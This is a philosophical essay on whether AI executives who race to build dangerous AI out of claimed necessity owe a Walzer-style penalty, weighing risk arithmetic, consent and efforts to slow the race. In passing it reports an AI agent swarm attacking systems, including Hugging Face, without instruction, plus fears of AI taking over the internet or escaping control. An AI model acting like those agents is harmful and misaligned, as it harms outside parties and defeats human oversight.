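# Should AI Leaders Who Race out of Necessity Accept Punishment? Walzer's Demand Applied to Executives

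## What did Walzer ask of rulers who do wrong for good reasons?

Suppose the head of a company that builds the most advanced AI systems calls the race to build them dangerous but speeds it up anyway, because he believes worse people would win if he stood aside. If he is right about those people, does he still owe something for the danger he adds? Could punishment be part of what he owes?

For fifty years, philosophers have argued about a similar question concerning rulers, which they call the problem of *dirty hands*. A person has dirty hands when he does the best thing available and still commits a real moral wrong by doing it. The idea is at least as old as Machiavelli, but the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) gave it its modern form in *Political Action* and took the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. A Communist leader in the play says he has plunged his hands in filth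 and blood, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer answers that nobody can. He also thinks that a ruler who rightly does wrong should be penalized for it, which is the part of his argument most relevant to company heads. Leo Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, finds punishment central to Walzer's article and complains that commentators seldom acknowledge it.

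A *racing leader* is the head of a frontier AI company who speeds up development that he calls dangerous. *Claimed necessity* is his argument that abstaining would leave the technology to more dangerous developers. Walzer's 1973 article is about politicians, so this section starts with what he demands of them.

### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

Walzer's article grew out of a debate among philosophers about the rules of war. Thomas Nagel had suggested that a person can face two courses of action that are both wrong. R. B. Brandt disagreed, arguing that careful enough calculation will always show either that one course is right or that the choice doesn't matter. R. M. Hare explained the apparent dilemma as a clash between the simple principles people learn in their moral education and a higher level of moral thinking, at which the clash disappears. Walzer sided with Nagel, and most of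 Walzer's colleagues thought he was confused. Christina Nick and Stephen de Wijze, who edited *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (2023) for the article's fiftieth anniversary, recount his remark that teachers sometimes assigned it to first-year students as an example of incoherence. They also trace the article's torture example to the Algerian War.

Walzer focuses on politicians. He starts from the common belief that they are morally worse than the rest of us, and asks what separates them from other entrepreneurs who hustle and lie. He finds three differences. Politicians claim to act for everyone, and in everyone's name, while also serving themselves. They rule over other people and take risks on their behalf. And they use or threaten violence. He adds that a politician who would like to behave better probably can't, because plenty of rivals are ready to lie for power and glory, and those rivals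 set the terms of the competition. He allows that people get dirty hands in private life too, but holds that politics shows the problem at its most dramatic.

In Walzer's first case, a small one, a decent candidate must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss to win an election that ought to be won. The boss wants school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate is reluctant, and his reluctance is interesting if it comes from more than distaste for the boss. His supporters may back him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may also think the deal dishonest, wonder whether he wants it for the cause or for himself, or fear that it will later stop him from doing the things that made the campaign worthwhile. Walzer wants this candidate, rather than some other politician, to make the deal because he has these scruples. Afterwards the candidate will believe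 that he is guilty, not just feel bad.

The second case is harder to dismiss. A politician wins office during a long colonial war by sincerely promising peace. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate, and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. His officials have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within twenty-four hours. The politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so often during his campaign.

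Walzer argues that regret is not enough from a politician who does wrong for good reasons. He compares the politician with a soldier described by St Augustine, who fights in a just war and is melancholy about the killing. Augustine thinks the killing is sad but not wrong, so melancholy is all we can ask of the soldier. The politician, however, has committed what Walzer calls a moral crime, and if he is a good man he will know it. Walzer writes that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him," meaning that his willingness to acknowledge and carry his guilt is the only evidence he can give that he is neither too good for politics nor too bad for it.

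In both stories, the man in a sense chose his dilemma. The candidate decided to run, and the peacemaker sought office in the middle of a war. Walzer thinks ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions where they might have to do terrible things, and that good people should be slow to give up that right. He says explicitly that his cases are not about people who face a dilemma without having sought the position.

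### Why the good ruler is not innocent

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would call both men innocent because they chose the best outcome. The utilitarian might even say we should honour them for making a hard decision well.

Walzer considers several ways of defending that verdict. One treats each choice as standing alone, so that a person who weighs the consequences seriously and in good faith can make a mistake but can't commit a crime. He replies that nobody lives like this. People share rules that limit what they do, and they have to explain themselves to others when they break them. The utilitarian can then accept the rules, but only as guidelines that sum up what has worked before and that a careful person may override without guilt. Walzer replies by looking at what people say when they have broken a rule.

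Rulers who do wrong for good reasons usually offer a mix of justification and excuse, which Walzer separates using a distinction from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. To *justify* an act is to deny fault, and to *excuse* it is to admit fault but plead circumstances. Hamlet does both when he speaks harshly to his mother and says, "I must be cruel only to be kind." "I must be cruel" is an excuse, because he admits the cruelty but says he has no choice. The rest is a justification, because he expects a greater kindness to result. But the justification does not go far enough for him to claim that he isn't really being cruel. If the rule against cruelty were only a guideline, he would have no fault to admit.

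On a subtler utilitarian view, guilt is useful. People who feel guilty about breaking rules will break them less often and only when disaster is close, so it is good that good people feel guilty, even when they have done nothing wrong. Walzer thinks this view is self-defeating, because a man who is convinced that his guilt is merely useful, and that he is innocent, will tend to stop feeling it.

Walzer illustrates this with a firing squad. Armies sometimes give blank cartridges to some members of a squad so that no one knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is rightful and the men suffer only from a natural horror of killing, the blanks are a kindness. But a man might believe the prisoner is innocent and join the squad anyway for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him, we can conclude that he never seriously believed the prisoner was innocent.

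The example shows that guilt can rest on a belief rather than on squeamishness, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. The philosopher Kai Nielsen, whose criticism appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, can accept the whole story and still insist that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. On Nielsen's view, a person faced with two evils should pick the lesser and is not guilty for doing so. Walzer has no decisive reply. His evidence is nearly always how people talk and what they expect of each other after someone breaks a serious rule. He defends using it on the grounds that if popular morality keeps resisting utilitarianism, there may be something to learn from the resistance. Someone who gives this evidence no weight will see nothing for the ruler to atone for, and so no question about punishment.

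In a footnote, Walzer considers another way a ruler might escape guilt, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, the ruler's anguish is really uncertainty about whether a good outcome will justify him and end his guilt or a bad one will make him a criminal. Walzer accepts that a good outcome would bring relief. But he can't see why it would change what the man did, and he points out that outcomes have many causes, including luck. The victims might absolve him, but "history has no powers of absolution." The same answer would apply to an AI leader who races and expects a safe outcome to absolve him.

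A person who commits a justified wrong still owes or feels something afterward, such as guilt, an apology, repair or a penalty. Philosophers now call this the *moral remainder*. Walzer doesn't use the phrase, but Zaibert is surely right that he means it, since Walzer writes that rules still stand after someone has overridden them. Walzer also mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that what remains may be a duty to make reparations. Walzer regards this duty as closely connected with guilt, though Nozick did not call it guilt.

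Austin defines a justification as a denial of fault, so a "justified wrong" looks like a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer conflates justification with excuse. He treats the dirty-handed act as justified, which should mean that it needs no excuse, but he also wants an admission of fault. Tamar Meisels, in her work on terrorism and torture, avoids the contradiction by treating dirty hands only as grounds for excuse. But then the ruler no longer did the right thing, which removes the puzzle that interested Walzer. Zaibert suggests a better solution, which is to weaken what justification means. An act is justified on balance when the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, but the outweighed reasons keep some force. This is the sense in which writers on dirty hands speak of a justified wrong. It leaves open how much force those reasons keep,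 and in particular whether they can be grounds for a penalty.

### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer considers three traditions of thought about what should happen to the torturer if he is guilty, using one representative for each. He says that each seems partly right to him, but that he can't combine them into a view that is wholly right.

Walzer starts with Machiavelli, who holds that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must be ready to do terrible things, as Romulus murdered his brother and Numa lied to the people. Machiavelli writes that "when the act accuses, the result excuses." Walzer thinks the successful prince is excused only in the sense that other people agree the results were worth it, or forget his crimes while they praise him. Many readers take Machiavelli to mean that good results make the act right, but Walzer objects that nobody would then need to learn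 how *not* to be good, which is what Machiavelli sets out to teach. The prince's reward for success is power and glory, and if he does bad things badly he gets nothing, however good his intentions.

Walzer complains that Machiavelli names no penalty for the prince who does wrong. Machiavelli also doesn't tell us what the prince thinks of himself, and Walzer guesses that he basks in his glory. If so, it is hard to understand why he was ever reluctant to do wrong, and once his career is under way, only prudence limits what he does.

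The German sociologist Max Weber describes the missing inner life. The politician at the end of his essay "Politics as a Vocation" accepts that his calling involves violence and that he will lose his soul to it. He is a tragic hero who suffers for his choices long after he has made them. Walzer admires the portrait up to a point, but he objects that nobody else can check the hero's suffering. Because the hero "himself fixes the price he pays," we suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, often wrongly but not always.

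Walzer concludes that a ruler's suffering sometimes needs to be expressed publicly because, like punishment, it confirms the commonsense view that certain acts are wrong. He also thinks it sometimes needs a public limit, since citizens are not better off with a ruler who thinks himself damned, and a politician with dirty hands should have some hope of getting them clean.

Walzer calls the last tradition Catholic and illustrates it with *The Just Assassins*, a play by the lapsed Catholic Albert Camus about terrorists in tsarist Russia. They kill, and are prepared to die for having killed. They consent to being criminals, and believe that by dying they leave nobody anything to reproach them with. Their execution completes the act, and unlike Weber's hero, they die happy. Although the despotic government they are attacking executes them, Walzer reads their deaths more as self-punishment and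 expiation than as something the state does to them.

Walzer admits that the argument sounds a little bizarre in this form. In a preface, Camus wrote that anyone who goes beyond the limits of political action must at least accept death, and Walzer drily wonders what more Camus had in mind. Still, he is "inclined to think" this the most attractive of the three views, for the modest reason that it forces us to imagine a punishment or penance that fits the crime, and so to look closely at the crime. Machiavelli doesn't require the prince to examine his crime, and Weber's hero mostly examines himself instead.

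### A penalty with nobody to impose it

Walzer writes that a politician who does bad in order to do good "commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty." Once he has served it, his hands are clean again, or as clean as human hands can be. A *determinate penalty* is a fixed punishment that fits a particular wrong and then is over, unlike Weber's endless anguish. Walzer gives one historical illustration, in a footnote. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, thought that soldiers who had killed in war might do well to abstain from communion for three years. Walzer notes that Basil was worried about impurity, which is close to guilt but not the same. Still, the abstention has a beginning and an end, which makes it a much more usable example of such a penalty than the scaffold.

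Walzer explains the idea by comparing just assassination with civil disobedience. In both, people break rules to do what they believe they should, then take responsibility by accepting punishment or doing penance. (Whether civil disobedients owe this is disputed.) From here on, "accepting punishment" means openly admitting a wrong and submitting to a burden imposed because of it, without trying to escape or offset that burden.

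Walzer acknowledges that the comparison fails in one important respect. The state is usually ready to punish someone who breaks the law for moral reasons, but when a politician breaks moral rules for reasons of state, "no one provides the punishment." There is rarely anyone to enforce moral rules against him, largely because he acts in an official capacity. Walzer can think of no authority that could do so apart from the priest and the confessional.

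Walzer states only part of his proposal firmly. He asserts that the torturer is guilty and that a penalty is due, and in the closing paragraph he writes of Sartre's lying and killing Communist that "we must make sure he pays the price." He is more careful about how the politician should respond to his own guilt. The politician should acknowledge and bear it, and *perhaps* repent and do penance. The best-known part of the proposal, in which citizens honour a man for the good he did and punish him for the bad, is wholly conditional. Walzer says we would do this *if* moral rules had an enforcer, and that dirty hands would then be no problem. The article describes no court or scale of penalties, and it gives no worked example of a democratic politician who was punished.

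Walzer also offers no theory of punishment. We would punish the ruler "for the same reasons we punish anyone else," he writes, and he declines to defend any view of what those reasons are. This is a large omission, since critics have objected that the usual reasons stop applying when someone has done the best thing available. He does hint at what the penalty would be for. Besides confirming that the act was wrong, it would keep the stakes high for politicians, who never know for certain that the terrible thing is necessary. They commit "crimes that they only *think* ought to be committed" (emphasis added), and the rest of us don't want them to do it too quickly or too often. This is a reason to punish even the ruler who turns out to be right, because he had to decide before anyone could know that he was.

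With no executioner to punish such rulers, Walzer falls back on "philosophic reiteration and political activity," which is a thin answer. His one concrete idea is that politicians might tell fewer lies if citizens denied power and glory to the greatest liars. But he undercuts this at once, with some irony, by excepting the lucky few whose extraordinary achievements make everyone forget their lies. That exception would excuse exactly the rulers who succeed, which was also the problem with Machiavelli's view.

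At the end of the article, Walzer says that citizens who punish the ruler will dirty their own hands by doing it and will then owe a penalty themselves. He doesn't explain why. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the punishers do wrong because the ruler, having acted rightly, is in some sense innocent. But then they need punishing too, as does whoever punishes them, and so on without end. Zaibert thinks that all punishment dirties the punisher's hands because it deliberately makes someone suffer, and he considers the problem real whether or not it amounts to a strict regress. He is also uneasy that Walzer asks for a "determinate" crime and penalty after spending most of the article showing that moral life is too complicated for neat verdicts. This tension may be less damaging than it seems, since a court can fix a sentence without claiming to have measured the wrong exactly.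 Walzer mainly wants a fixed penalty so that the guilty man doesn't set it himself and so that it comes to an end.

### How bad must things be?

Walzer's two cases suggest that little needs to be at stake for a politician to face the problem of dirty hands. The first involves only an election and an important municipal contract. He even writes that it is "often right" to get one's hands dirty in politics.

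Later he set a much higher threshold for such acts. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the Second World War, though this meant killing civilians on purpose, because a Nazi victory was close and would have been a catastrophe. He called this condition *supreme emergency*, a threat to the survival of a whole community. Once the danger had receded, he argued, the same bombing was a crime. Walzer (1988) returned to the subject in *Emergency ethics*, a lecture at the US Air Force Academy. In the version he published in 2004, he explicitly tied supreme emergency to dirty hands, which he wrote are not permissible when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community" is at stake.

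The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dramatic shift, and at first glance that seems right. Neither the deal with the ward boss nor the bombs in the apartment buildings, terrible as they are, come close to communal death. If the later sentence applies to every case, neither of the original examples counts as dirty hands, and a racing leader could claim dirty hands only by showing that a whole community's survival depended on his staying in the race.

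But Walzer's more recent remarks count against reading it so widely. For the 2023 anniversary issue of the *Journal of Ethics*, he wrote a short piece, *Dirty Hands Revisited*, and gave an interview to de Wijze. In the passages that Nick and de Wijze quote, he explains that he wanted only a genuine supreme emergency to excuse a gross violation of the rules of war, and he hesitates even over the word "justify." When de Wijze suggests that the threshold must be lower in civilian life, Walzer replies, "Right, but the issue is of the same sort." So the strict test applies to war, where the wrong is killing innocent people in large numbers, and it can take less to outweigh lesser wrongs in peacetime. This fits the 1973 cases but is hard to reconcile with the unqualified wording of 2004, and it leaves the peacetime threshold undefined.

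For Walzer, it also matters whether a leader intends the harm. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Michael Neu objects to reserving the idea of dirty hands in war for leaders who intentionally kill innocent people. He argues that a leader who has moral reasons to do something he foresees will kill innocents already faces a supreme emergency, whether or not he intends the deaths. Walzer rejects this argument in the anniversary issue.

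He also still holds that a politician who refuses to order the torture, when it would very probably have stopped the bomb, fails in his duty to protect his citizens but keeps his hands clean. Nick thinks this can't be right. She argues that if dirty hands come from violating a serious moral value, the refuser has them too, and that no one can keep clean hands once the choice arises. On her account, a company head who drops out of the race and leaves it to worse people would also have dirty hands.

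## Does an AI leader who races out of claimed necessity have dirty hands?

Nick's conclusion holds only if the company head really is choosing between two wrongs. Racing must be better than dropping out, and it must still wrong somebody. AI leaders have written much more about the first condition than about the second.

### What the leaders say

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the fullest statement of claimed necessity in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the idea of stopping AI or slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable." If one company doesn't build it, he argues, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he can't see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He doesn't think AI is bound to turn against people, or even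 that it probably will, but he calls this a real risk and admits that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control.

By September Amodei was more worried, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. But he still claimed that building AI was necessary, because not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, even though building it too fast would be "reckless." Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China,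 projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within hours, though that doesn't commit them to every argument in it. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that Altman has separately accepted that AI could escape human control.

Many of their employees make a similar argument about competition. In July, 1,171 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes his later view that no lab has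 solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

Competitive pressure alone does not make racing necessary. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition, profit and a White House that doesn't want to lose its edge over China stand in the way. A leader who claims necessity has to show that slowing down would harm the public, not merely his company.

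### Whom does racing wrong?

In Walzer's torture case, we know who was wronged and how. It is harder to say who is wronged by racing, or how, because most of the damage it might do hasn't happened and may never happen.

The most obvious wrong a racing leader might commit is exposing people to a grave risk without their consent. If a surgeon performs a dangerous operation without asking a patient who is awake and able to answer, the surgeon wrongs the patient even if the operation was worth the risk. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, but a leader who races goes ahead before society has had that say.

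But if he is right that racing lowers the total risk, the people he exposes have better odds than they would have had without him. That is not true of Walzer's prisoner, who suffers for the sake of other people. This difference is a serious problem for the claim that racing is wrong even when it is for the best. The surgeon example answers only part of the problem, by showing that people can have a complaint about who made a decision even when it improved their chances. That wrong is less serious than torture, though the leader does it to far more people.

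The risk also falls unevenly. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the experiment. If a faster race causes more accidents like that one, some of the people they hurt will be worse off even if the average person is safer.

A second candidate is speeding up rivals. Huamani and Chan attribute some of the recent leaps in AI to competition between the companies, so each company's progress puts pressure on the others. It is less clear whether this dirties the leader's own hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Rubenstein's work on aid agencies in refugee camps, where armed groups exploit the food and medicine the agencies bring. The agencies contribute to great harm, but they don't intend it, and other people do it. Rubenstein suggests that they have "spattered hands" rather than dirty ones. The term suits a leader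 whose rivals cut corners to keep up with him, but it suits him less well when the danger comes from his own company's system, even though he doesn't intend that harm either.

The third possible wrong is breaking a safety promise. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays a report by Axios, Anthropic had promised to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks, then rewrote the promise so that it would hold back only while it believed it had a significant lead. Atlas Daily is a weak source for the details, but the example illustrates the wrong. It resembles the deal with the ward boss, which lets down the candidate's own supporters. People who joined or trusted a company because of its promise have a complaint if the company breaks it, however likely disaster turns out to be.

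### Three verdicts

One possible verdict is that racing is simply permissible, as Nielsen would say if racing were the lesser evil. The leader would then owe no apology, repair or penalty.

Thomas Hobbes offers another way to reach this verdict. He thought that a man who kept his promises where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others," and so had no duty to act on the moral rules there. C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, replies that this makes most sense for duties that depend on agreement. If Coady is right, Hobbes's argument might release a leader from a safety pledge that all his rivals had made and then broken, but not from the duty to avoid endangering strangers, which never depended on what his rivals did.

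A second verdict is that racing wasn't necessary, because it makes things worse or because the leader could have done as much good in a less dangerous way. If so, he has committed an ordinary wrong. He might still have an excuse if he made an honest mistake after careful inquiry, but he can't say that he did the right thing. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* takes roughly this view of Amodei. When one country arms itself out of fear, others see a threat and arm themselves too, which political scientists call the *security dilemma*. The article argues that by treating China as an enemy to outrun, Amodei helps create the danger he wants to avoid. It also argues that he confuses a government that represses its own people with one that threatens other countries, and that the United States is the greater threat abroad. Whether or not that last claim is right, if rivals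 speed up because Amodei does, he can't treat their speed as a fixed fact that justifies his own.

Moral absolutists, who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, could condemn racing even if it were truly necessary. Nobody may poison a neighbour just because another poisoner would use a larger dose. If building a machine that might kill everyone is wrong in the same way, the leader should refuse to build it, whatever his rivals do. But the comparison is strained, because the poisoner means to kill, while the leader is trying to prevent deaths.

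Walzer's demand applies only on the third verdict, that racing is both the best thing available and still a wrong. A leader who pleads dirty hands therefore claims to know that the race would go worse without him. He also concedes that he is wronging people, which is a bigger concession than admitting that his product is dangerous.

### When would racing lower the risk?

Part of the claim of necessity is arithmetic. Suppose that a leader who stays out leaves the race to a rival, and that the risk of catastrophe if the rival wins is *b*. If the leader races, he finishes first with probability *q*, and the risk is then *a*. Otherwise the rival wins after all. One more competitor also makes everyone hurry, which adds a risk *d*. The total risk if he races is

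*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* + *d*,

and this is lower than *b* only if

*q*(*b* − *a*) > *d*.

The leader's chance of winning, multiplied by how much safer he is than the rival, must be greater than the danger he adds by speeding things up.

The figures below are invented. In every row the total risk is 20% if he stays out.

| Chance he wins (*q*) | Risk if he wins (*a*) | Risk if the rival wins (*b*) | Risk added by speed (*d*) | Total risk if he races |
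|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 1 point | 18% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 5 points | 22% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 20% | 1 point | 20.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 1 point | 20% |

In the first two rows, the leader is twice as safe as his rival, and his racing lowers everyone's risk by 3 points before we count the risk that speed adds. Racing therefore reduces risk overall if speed adds 1 point and increases it if speed adds 5. In the third row, he is only a little safer than his rival, so even 1 point of added risk outweighs the benefit of racing. In the fourth, he is much safer but unlikely to win, and his racing makes no difference.

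Amodei's two reasons for racing also bear on different terms of the inequality. If other companies would build AI nearly as fast without him, his racing adds little speed, so *d* is small. But that doesn't show he is safer than they are. If they are just as careful, *b* equals *a*, the left side is zero, and any added speed makes racing harmful. So he also has to claim that whoever wins in his place would be worse. He claims this about authoritarian governments, but his closest competitors are other American companies, and to justify racing against them he has to say that they are more dangerous than he is.

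His argument about China also justifies only as much speed as American companies need to stay ahead of Chinese projects. By his own account, they can slow down as far as their lead allows, so any speed beyond that needs another defence.

The inequality leaves out effects that a real calculation would include. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top," in which a successful and careful company makes its competitors more careful. That would lower the risk even if Anthropic lost. But if the head of a leading company closed it and explained that its product might kill everyone, legislators and his rivals' employees might take the danger more seriously, and the risk without him could fall below 20%.

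The inequality also leaves out the benefits of AI, which matter greatly to Amodei. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Earlier cures might be a good reason to hurry, but that is a different argument from necessity. A leader who makes it is exposing people to more danger in return for earlier cures, and it is even harder to see why he shouldn't have to ask them first.

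The leader and his staff have to estimate these figures, and he is a poor judge of them. He will probably overrate his own carefulness and his chance of winning, as founders do. He also has money at stake. Huamani and Chan describe Anthropic and OpenAI as heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI has postponed its own. Amodei, writing about civilization as a whole, calls AI a "glittering prize" and says that the money to be made from it is a trap that makes restraint very hard. The same prize tempts him. There is also a selection effect, because people who think the figures weigh against racing tend not to found AI companies, and some who later come to think so leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he believed that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives."

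The leaders' estimates can't all be right, either. Suppose two of them each believe their own company carries a risk of 10% and everyone else's a risk of 20%. Each has a 0.3 chance of winning and adds 2 percentage points to the total risk by racing, so each calculates that joining the race cuts the total from 20% to 19%. If every company in fact carries a risk of 20%, the two leaders, both acting in good faith, have together raised the total to 24%.

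Outsiders could check some of this. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and they might be able to tell whether his estimate of *a* is honest. They would find *b* and *d* much harder to check, because those depend on how rivals behave, often in secret. So even a closely inspected leader is guessing about much of the calculation, and a difference of a point or two can reverse the answer.

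The claim of necessity may still be true. Walzer's politician was guessing too, but he would find out within a day whether the prisoner knew where the bombs were. A racing leader may have to act on his guess for years, while his company grows richer from it.

### Is a company head enough like a ruler?

Walzer says politicians differ from "other entrepreneurs" in that they act in our name, rule us and use violence. Each difference can serve as a test for a company head.

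An AI leader passes the first test in one sense, since Walzer requires only that a politician *claim* to act on our behalf. Amodei presents the race partly as a way to protect democratic countries from subjugation, which is a claim to act for whole populations. But voters can at least remove a politician who makes such a claim, and nobody elected the head of Anthropic. (Whether the public has authorised the race in some other way is a separate matter.)

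An AI leader doesn't rule us in the ordinary sense. He can't tax people or forbid them to do things, and OpenAI has said explicitly that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But one thing Walzer says about ruling fits him very well. The politician takes chances for our greater good that put us in danger, and politics is "his adventure," not always ours. Walzer adds that a politician has, or pretends to have, a confidence in his own judgment that would be presumptuous in anyone. A private citizen who decides what risk of extinction the rest of the world should run is at least as presumptuous.

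The AI leader mostly fails the third test, the use of violence. The company has no police or army. Current Affairs objects that Amodei wants to supply AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, but the government would decide whether to use force. If violence is what makes politics special, the AI leader is more like an arms manufacturer than a president.

None of this rules out dirty hands in business, since Walzer allows them in private life. In business ethics, Muel Kaptein and Johan Wempe's *The Balanced Company* (2002) uses the term for conflicts between a company's interests and those of the people it affects. It distinguishes these from "entangled hands," where the private interests of people inside the company get mixed up with their work for it. A racing leader may well have both problems, because the decision he defends as a public duty can also make him very rich.

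Wesley Cragg has written about bribery as a problem of dirty hands in business. A firm that pays bribes often pleads that its competitors will pay if it doesn't. The plea is weak because a firm that refuses is usually the main loser. An AI leader who says he must race because his competitors will is making the same kind of plea, and it is stronger only if his defeat would be dangerous for everyone else. If he would lose only market share, he is in the same position as the firm that bribes.

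The comparison with rulers also weakens the AI leader's case, because he has less reason than a ruler to do the wrong and less authority to do it. Walzer's politician has a duty to protect his citizens because of his office. Politicians often argue that they have no right to keep their hands clean, and Walzer thinks they may be correct, but that this is "not so clearly true of the rest of us." An AI leader who closed his company would disappoint investors and perhaps leave the world in more danger, but he would not be abandoning an office that the public had given him. He can't appeal to his duties as an executive either. Coady points out that a debt collector isn't entitled to torture a debtor just because he was hired to collect the debt, even when nothing else would get the money back.

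The executive may still have enough reason to race. If the risks are as great as he thinks, it would be odd if only officials were allowed to respond to them. Coady finds a bias towards states in Walzer's work on emergencies and sees no good reason for it, since a mother fighting for her children's survival in a slum may be under necessity as much as any government. Walzer's argument can therefore extend from rulers to executives. But an executive has no public office to help justify the act, so his whole case rests on the consequences and is only as good as his estimates of them.

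### Has he tried to end the race?

Philosophers usually describe a dirty-handed choice at a single moment, with the circumstances fixed. Coady thinks this is too static, and gives the example of what he calls *extrication*. A politician inherits an unjust war and wants to end it. Pulling out at once might abandon innocent people, so it may be best to keep fighting for a while. The fighting is defensible because she is using the time to get out, and afterwards she should change the policies and alliances that led to the war. Without such efforts, Coady writes, an appeal to necessity "should ring hollow."

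Walzer makes a similar complaint about terrorists who say that violence was their last resort. In a passage Coady quotes, Walzer replies that it was "not last in an actual series of actions." We can likewise ask a racing leader what else they tried before racing.

Amodei can point to efforts to make the race safer. He has pushed for regulation and for controls on the export of advanced chips to China, and he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected both. In June 2026 he asked the government to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month Anthropic also said that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause, though a summary by Fudan University adds that the company thought a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less. Anthropic took the first step of Amodei's three-step September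 plan, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second step requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third requires governments to do so, including authoritarian ones. Altman has made efforts too, and gave safety work as his reason for putting off OpenAI's stock market listing.

Sceptics doubt that this amounts to much. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have long announced one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeals were probably a bid to control their own regulation. His dare is a fair test of their sincerity, though not friendly advice, since he also thinks that slowing down would help China.

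An effort is better evidence of sincerity when the leader stands to lose something by it even if nobody follows him. Support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because they mainly hurt Chinese competitors. Embedded evaluators are stronger evidence, since they may find things that embarrass the company. A slower schedule would be the largest sacrifice, but as Umoh observes, the limits that Amodei proposes depend on the whole industry and not on Anthropic alone. He has a reason for that, since a company that slows down by itself may fall behind, but it makes his largest sacrifice conditional on other people's agreement.

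Amodei can't be blamed for every failure to secure a slowdown. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the country can't pause because China won't. Coady asks for efforts and admits that they may need luck to succeed. Amodei now calls for a slower pace, which counts somewhat in his favor. But in January he was telling the public that any substantial slowing was untenable. That counts against him, because the people who run the race make it harder to stop when they call it unstoppable.

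Some leaders might say that they joined the race to make it safer. Coady discusses a comparable argument by Victor Tadros, who defends joining a war one knows to be unjust to make others fight it with more restraint. Coady doubts that one soldier, under constant pressure to kill on orders, could restrain an army enough to make up for the wrongs he would have to commit or condone. The head of a leading AI company has much more influence than a soldier, but he is also under constant pressure to do what the race requires. If Atlas Daily is right about Anthropic's pledge, that pressure has already weakened one of the restraints he brought with him.

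A leader who helped start the race has another problem. Walzer says the politician in the torture case had no responsibility for the war and had steadily opposed it. Few heads of AI companies can say the same of the AI race. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the "scaling laws," the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. He later co-founded Anthropic, which competes at the frontier. Coxon describes the race as one between Anthropic and OpenAI, and if he is right, each company is a large part of why the other must race.

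This doesn't settle whether the leader should stop now. A leader might be right to race today even if it was wrong to help bring the race about. Similarly, a man who carelessly starts a fire is right to break down a neighbour's door to rescue the people inside, but he still has to answer for the fire, and he can't plead that it left him no choice.

Whether he was wrong at the time depends on what he could have known. The founders of a new company might reasonably have believed that a careful competitor would lower the risk, and the inequality applies to that decision too. The danger added by speed may have been greatest then, because they were adding a competitor to the race rather than keeping an existing one in it. If they ignored that danger, or never seriously tried to estimate it, they committed an ordinary wrong that necessity did not justify, and a penalty for racing now would not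 atone for it.

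## Why punish someone for doing the best thing available?

Suppose the founders were careful, the leader's estimates are right, and racing is the best thing he can do. He still exposes people to danger without asking them, so Walzer would say he owes a penalty. But a penalty deliberately makes someone worse off, and that needs a reason. Walzer says only that we would punish such people for the same reasons we punish anyone else, and it is doubtful that those reasons apply to someone who chose well.

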